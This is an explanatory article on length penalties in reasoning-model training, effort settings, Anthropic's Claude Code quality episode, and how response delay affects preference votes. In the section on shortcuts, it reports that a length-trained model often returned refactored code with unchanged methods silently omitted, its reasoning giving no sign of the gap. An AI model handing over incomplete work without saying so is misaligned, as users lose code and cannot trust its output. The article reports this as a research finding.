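A correct response earns at least 0.6 however long it is, so a policy never gains by giving a short wrong answer instead. In the hard-problem example, an attempt of typical length would have an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is better than giving up. Because the formula compares responses to the same question, it doesn't penalise responses to hard questions for using more reasoning than responses to easy ones.

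Arora and Zanette applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, and trained it for only 100 steps. Token use fell most on easy school problems, where long reasoning was least necessary. The model used about half as many tokens there, with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on the harder MATH problems, with a loss of about 1% in accuracy, and 16% fewer on the AIME, with slightly higher accuracy.

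The penalty's real strength also depends on how training calculates advantages. One example is a group of four responses with α at 0.4, where the correct ones are one standard deviation shorter or longer than average.

| Group | Short correct response | Long correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, two wrong: reward minus average | +0.49 | +0.31 |
| All correct: reward minus average | +0.09 | −0.09 |
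| All correct: after dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 |

Training encourages even the long correct responses when half the responses are wrong. If all four are correct, they differ only in length, and training gently discourages the long ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would make this small difference as strong as the usual difference between right and wrong. Lowering α would not weaken the effect in such a group, because the division cancels α out. Arora and Zanette used a method without this division.

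Other researchers have found that simple length penalties can lower accuracy. In an early experiment for *Think Right* (2025), favouring shorter attempts drastically reduced both length and accuracy. The researchers therefore gave a small minimum bonus to correct responses that were longer than the median. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) likewise reports that adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question.

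### Waiting until the model is right

The timing of the penalty can also matter. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) first tried an existing length reward from the start of training on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable. A model that has not yet learned to solve a puzzle may need long attempts to discover how.

Their alternative applies a penalty only when three conditions hold:

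1. The response is correct.
2. It is more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct response to the same question. For the logic puzzles, this margin was 200 tokens.
3. The policy's current accuracy is close to the best it has reached so far, in this case within five percentage points.

Correct responses within the margin receive a bonus of 0.5. For longer ones, the bonus falls with length, reaching −0.5 for the longest. For example, if the shortest correct response has 500 tokens and the longest has 1,500, a correct response of 650 tokens receives the full bonus and one of 1,000 receives none.

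The next table compares four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on the puzzles. The middle column shows how much compute training takes, and the last column shows how much the trained model takes to run.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Length reward in a separate second stage | 82% | 1,477 (first stage) | 763 |
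| Penalty with all three conditions | 93% | 889 | 535 |

The three conditions cut length during training by 40% and raised accuracy by 14 points. Yuan and colleagues also applied Arora and Zanette's penalty throughout, which reduced accuracy by 11 points, although it too applies only to correct answers. One difference from the original experiment is that Qwen2.5-7B had not yet learned to reason at length.

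The gain in accuracy didn't carry over to mathematics. In three training setups, the method shortened responses during training by 11–33% and left average accuracy within two points of ordinary training. In the logic experiment, removing the margin gave the shortest responses but lowered performance, which suggests that the shortest correct response is too strict a target.

Yuan and colleagues limit their claims to tasks where a program can reliably check whether an answer is correct. Most preference-based fine-tuning has no such check. A reward model's score could replace the check, but the penalty would then apply to whatever answers that model scores too highly. Requests for advice or fiction also have no shortest correct answer to measure a margin from.

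### Shortcuts learned from a length penalty

Even a penalty that applies only to correct answers may change how a model works on other tasks. In early 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's formula, then tested it on tasks it had not trained on. One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained a single mistake, "independant". Before this training, the model was right 94% of the time, usually by checking the text word by word. After training with α at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes.

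The model chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its strategy as well as its wording. Telling it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method. The drop is only suggestive, because it rests on about 100 attempts per model. The baseline was also the model before any of this training, so some of the change may not be due to the penalty.

In a second test, the model had to move one method out of a Python class and return the complete code. After the strongest length training, it usually made the change but often stopped before copying the remaining methods, which needed no edits. When the researchers rearranged the class so that a later method did need editing, performance recovered. The omissions therefore did not affect the essential part of the task, but a user who pasted the result into a program would lose code. The model's reasoning contained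 no sign that it would leave anything out.

The trained models also gave shorter refusals to requests involving fraud or deception, with fewer explanations. This may be a direct effect of the formula, which counts tokens in the answer as well as in the reasoning. On 100 ordinary chat requests, however, an AI judge compared a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it and found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information.

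One effect was favourable. When a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, models trained with the penalty more often acknowledged in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. This held even for responses of the same length, and the researchers could not explain it. Overall, the side effects look milder than those Lamparth and colleagues found when they subtracted a length penalty from a preference reward, but the models, tasks and tests differed too much for a direct comparison.

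### Effort settings and length instructions

Developers can also change how long a finished model reasons, since many reasoning models have an effort setting or a token budget. In the experiments by Gema and colleagues, OpenAI's o-series models offered low, medium and high effort, while Claude and the open models received a maximum number of reasoning tokens. These settings affect the length of reasoning but don't determine it exactly. Every model reasoned for longer when given a larger budget, but the budget and the actual length were only modestly related.

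A model can have separate settings for reasoning effort and answer length. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it gave developers one setting for reasoning effort and another for verbosity, so they could request long reasoning and a short answer. Without a verbosity setting, developers can ask for a short answer in the prompt.

Two changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, show what can go wrong with each kind of control. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave three causes for complaints that the assistant had become worse. The first was that Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium on March 4, because the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, the models performed slightly worse on most tasks at medium effort but were much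 faster.

Users could switch back to high effort, but soon after the change they began to report that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the lower default even after Anthropic added notices to make the setting clearer. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, after users said they would rather have the more capable setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks. It now describes the original change as the wrong trade-off.

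The second cause was an instruction about visible text. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, which Anthropic says made it better at hard problems but also used more tokens. With its release on April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. (A tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or opens a file, for instance.)

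Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

One possible reason a limit on visible text could affect code quality is that models do some of their reasoning in the words they write between tool calls. A model that writes down what it learned from a test can use it in the next step, but with only 25 words it may leave out something it needs later. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and the instruction took effect alongside other changes to the prompt.

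The third cause of the complaints was a bug between March 26 and April 10. It repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its previous choices. The bug overlapped with the lower effort setting for almost two weeks, so complaints from that time can't show how much each contributed.

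Neither the effort setting nor the word limit was a change in training, so the episode is not evidence that preference-based fine-tuning makes models shallow. Anthropic says it also used training, along with prompts and product design, to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it doesn't report the effects of that training separately. Its general view is that "the longer the model thinks, the better the output". That view is compatible with the failures Gema and colleagues found on tasks designed to distract, but it is too simple to apply to every question.

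### How response time affects votes

Longer reasoning also makes people wait, and the wait could influence the preference votes that developers use for training and evaluation. Votes would favour models that reason less if raters disliked waiting, or models that reason more if raters took a delay as a sign of careful thought.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, examined both possibilities with data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. To save money, the site sometimes reused an answer the same model had already given to the same question. It chose at random whether to show a visitor a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or a reused one, which appeared almost at once. The typical new answer took 4.3 seconds and the typical reused one took 0.3 seconds.

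Reused answers did much worse. The 265 texts that received decisive votes (those that were not ties) under both forms of delivery won 57% of these votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. When a text appeared at once, visitors were also less likely to call it complete and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect, although the words were identical.

This is unusually clear evidence that votes can depend on something other than the text, but it concerns how an answer is displayed, not how long the model reasoned. Most of the repeated questions were short, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers in the random draw. Gradual text may look like the product of more work, or it may be easier to read, and the data can't separate these explanations.

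For answers that did appear gradually, Chen and colleagues used delays caused by heavy traffic at the companies running the models to estimate how waiting affects votes. Simple comparisons can mislead because slow answers are often longer or come from stronger models. They found no clear effect. Their estimate for a doubling of the time ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so a large reward for slowness is unlikely. An answer twice as long won about 10 points more often, after adjusting for the models that wrote the two answers.

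Longer waits did make people less likely to continue. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use.

When both answers are slow, a vote doesn't measure the harm from waiting, because it only records which answer the visitor preferred. A developer who relies on votes could therefore lengthen a model's reasoning until users begin to leave, without seeing its ranking fall. The delays in this study came from traffic and not from extra reasoning, which might also have improved the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the harm from waiting by itself, and a developer choosing an effort setting would have to weigh it against any gain in quality.
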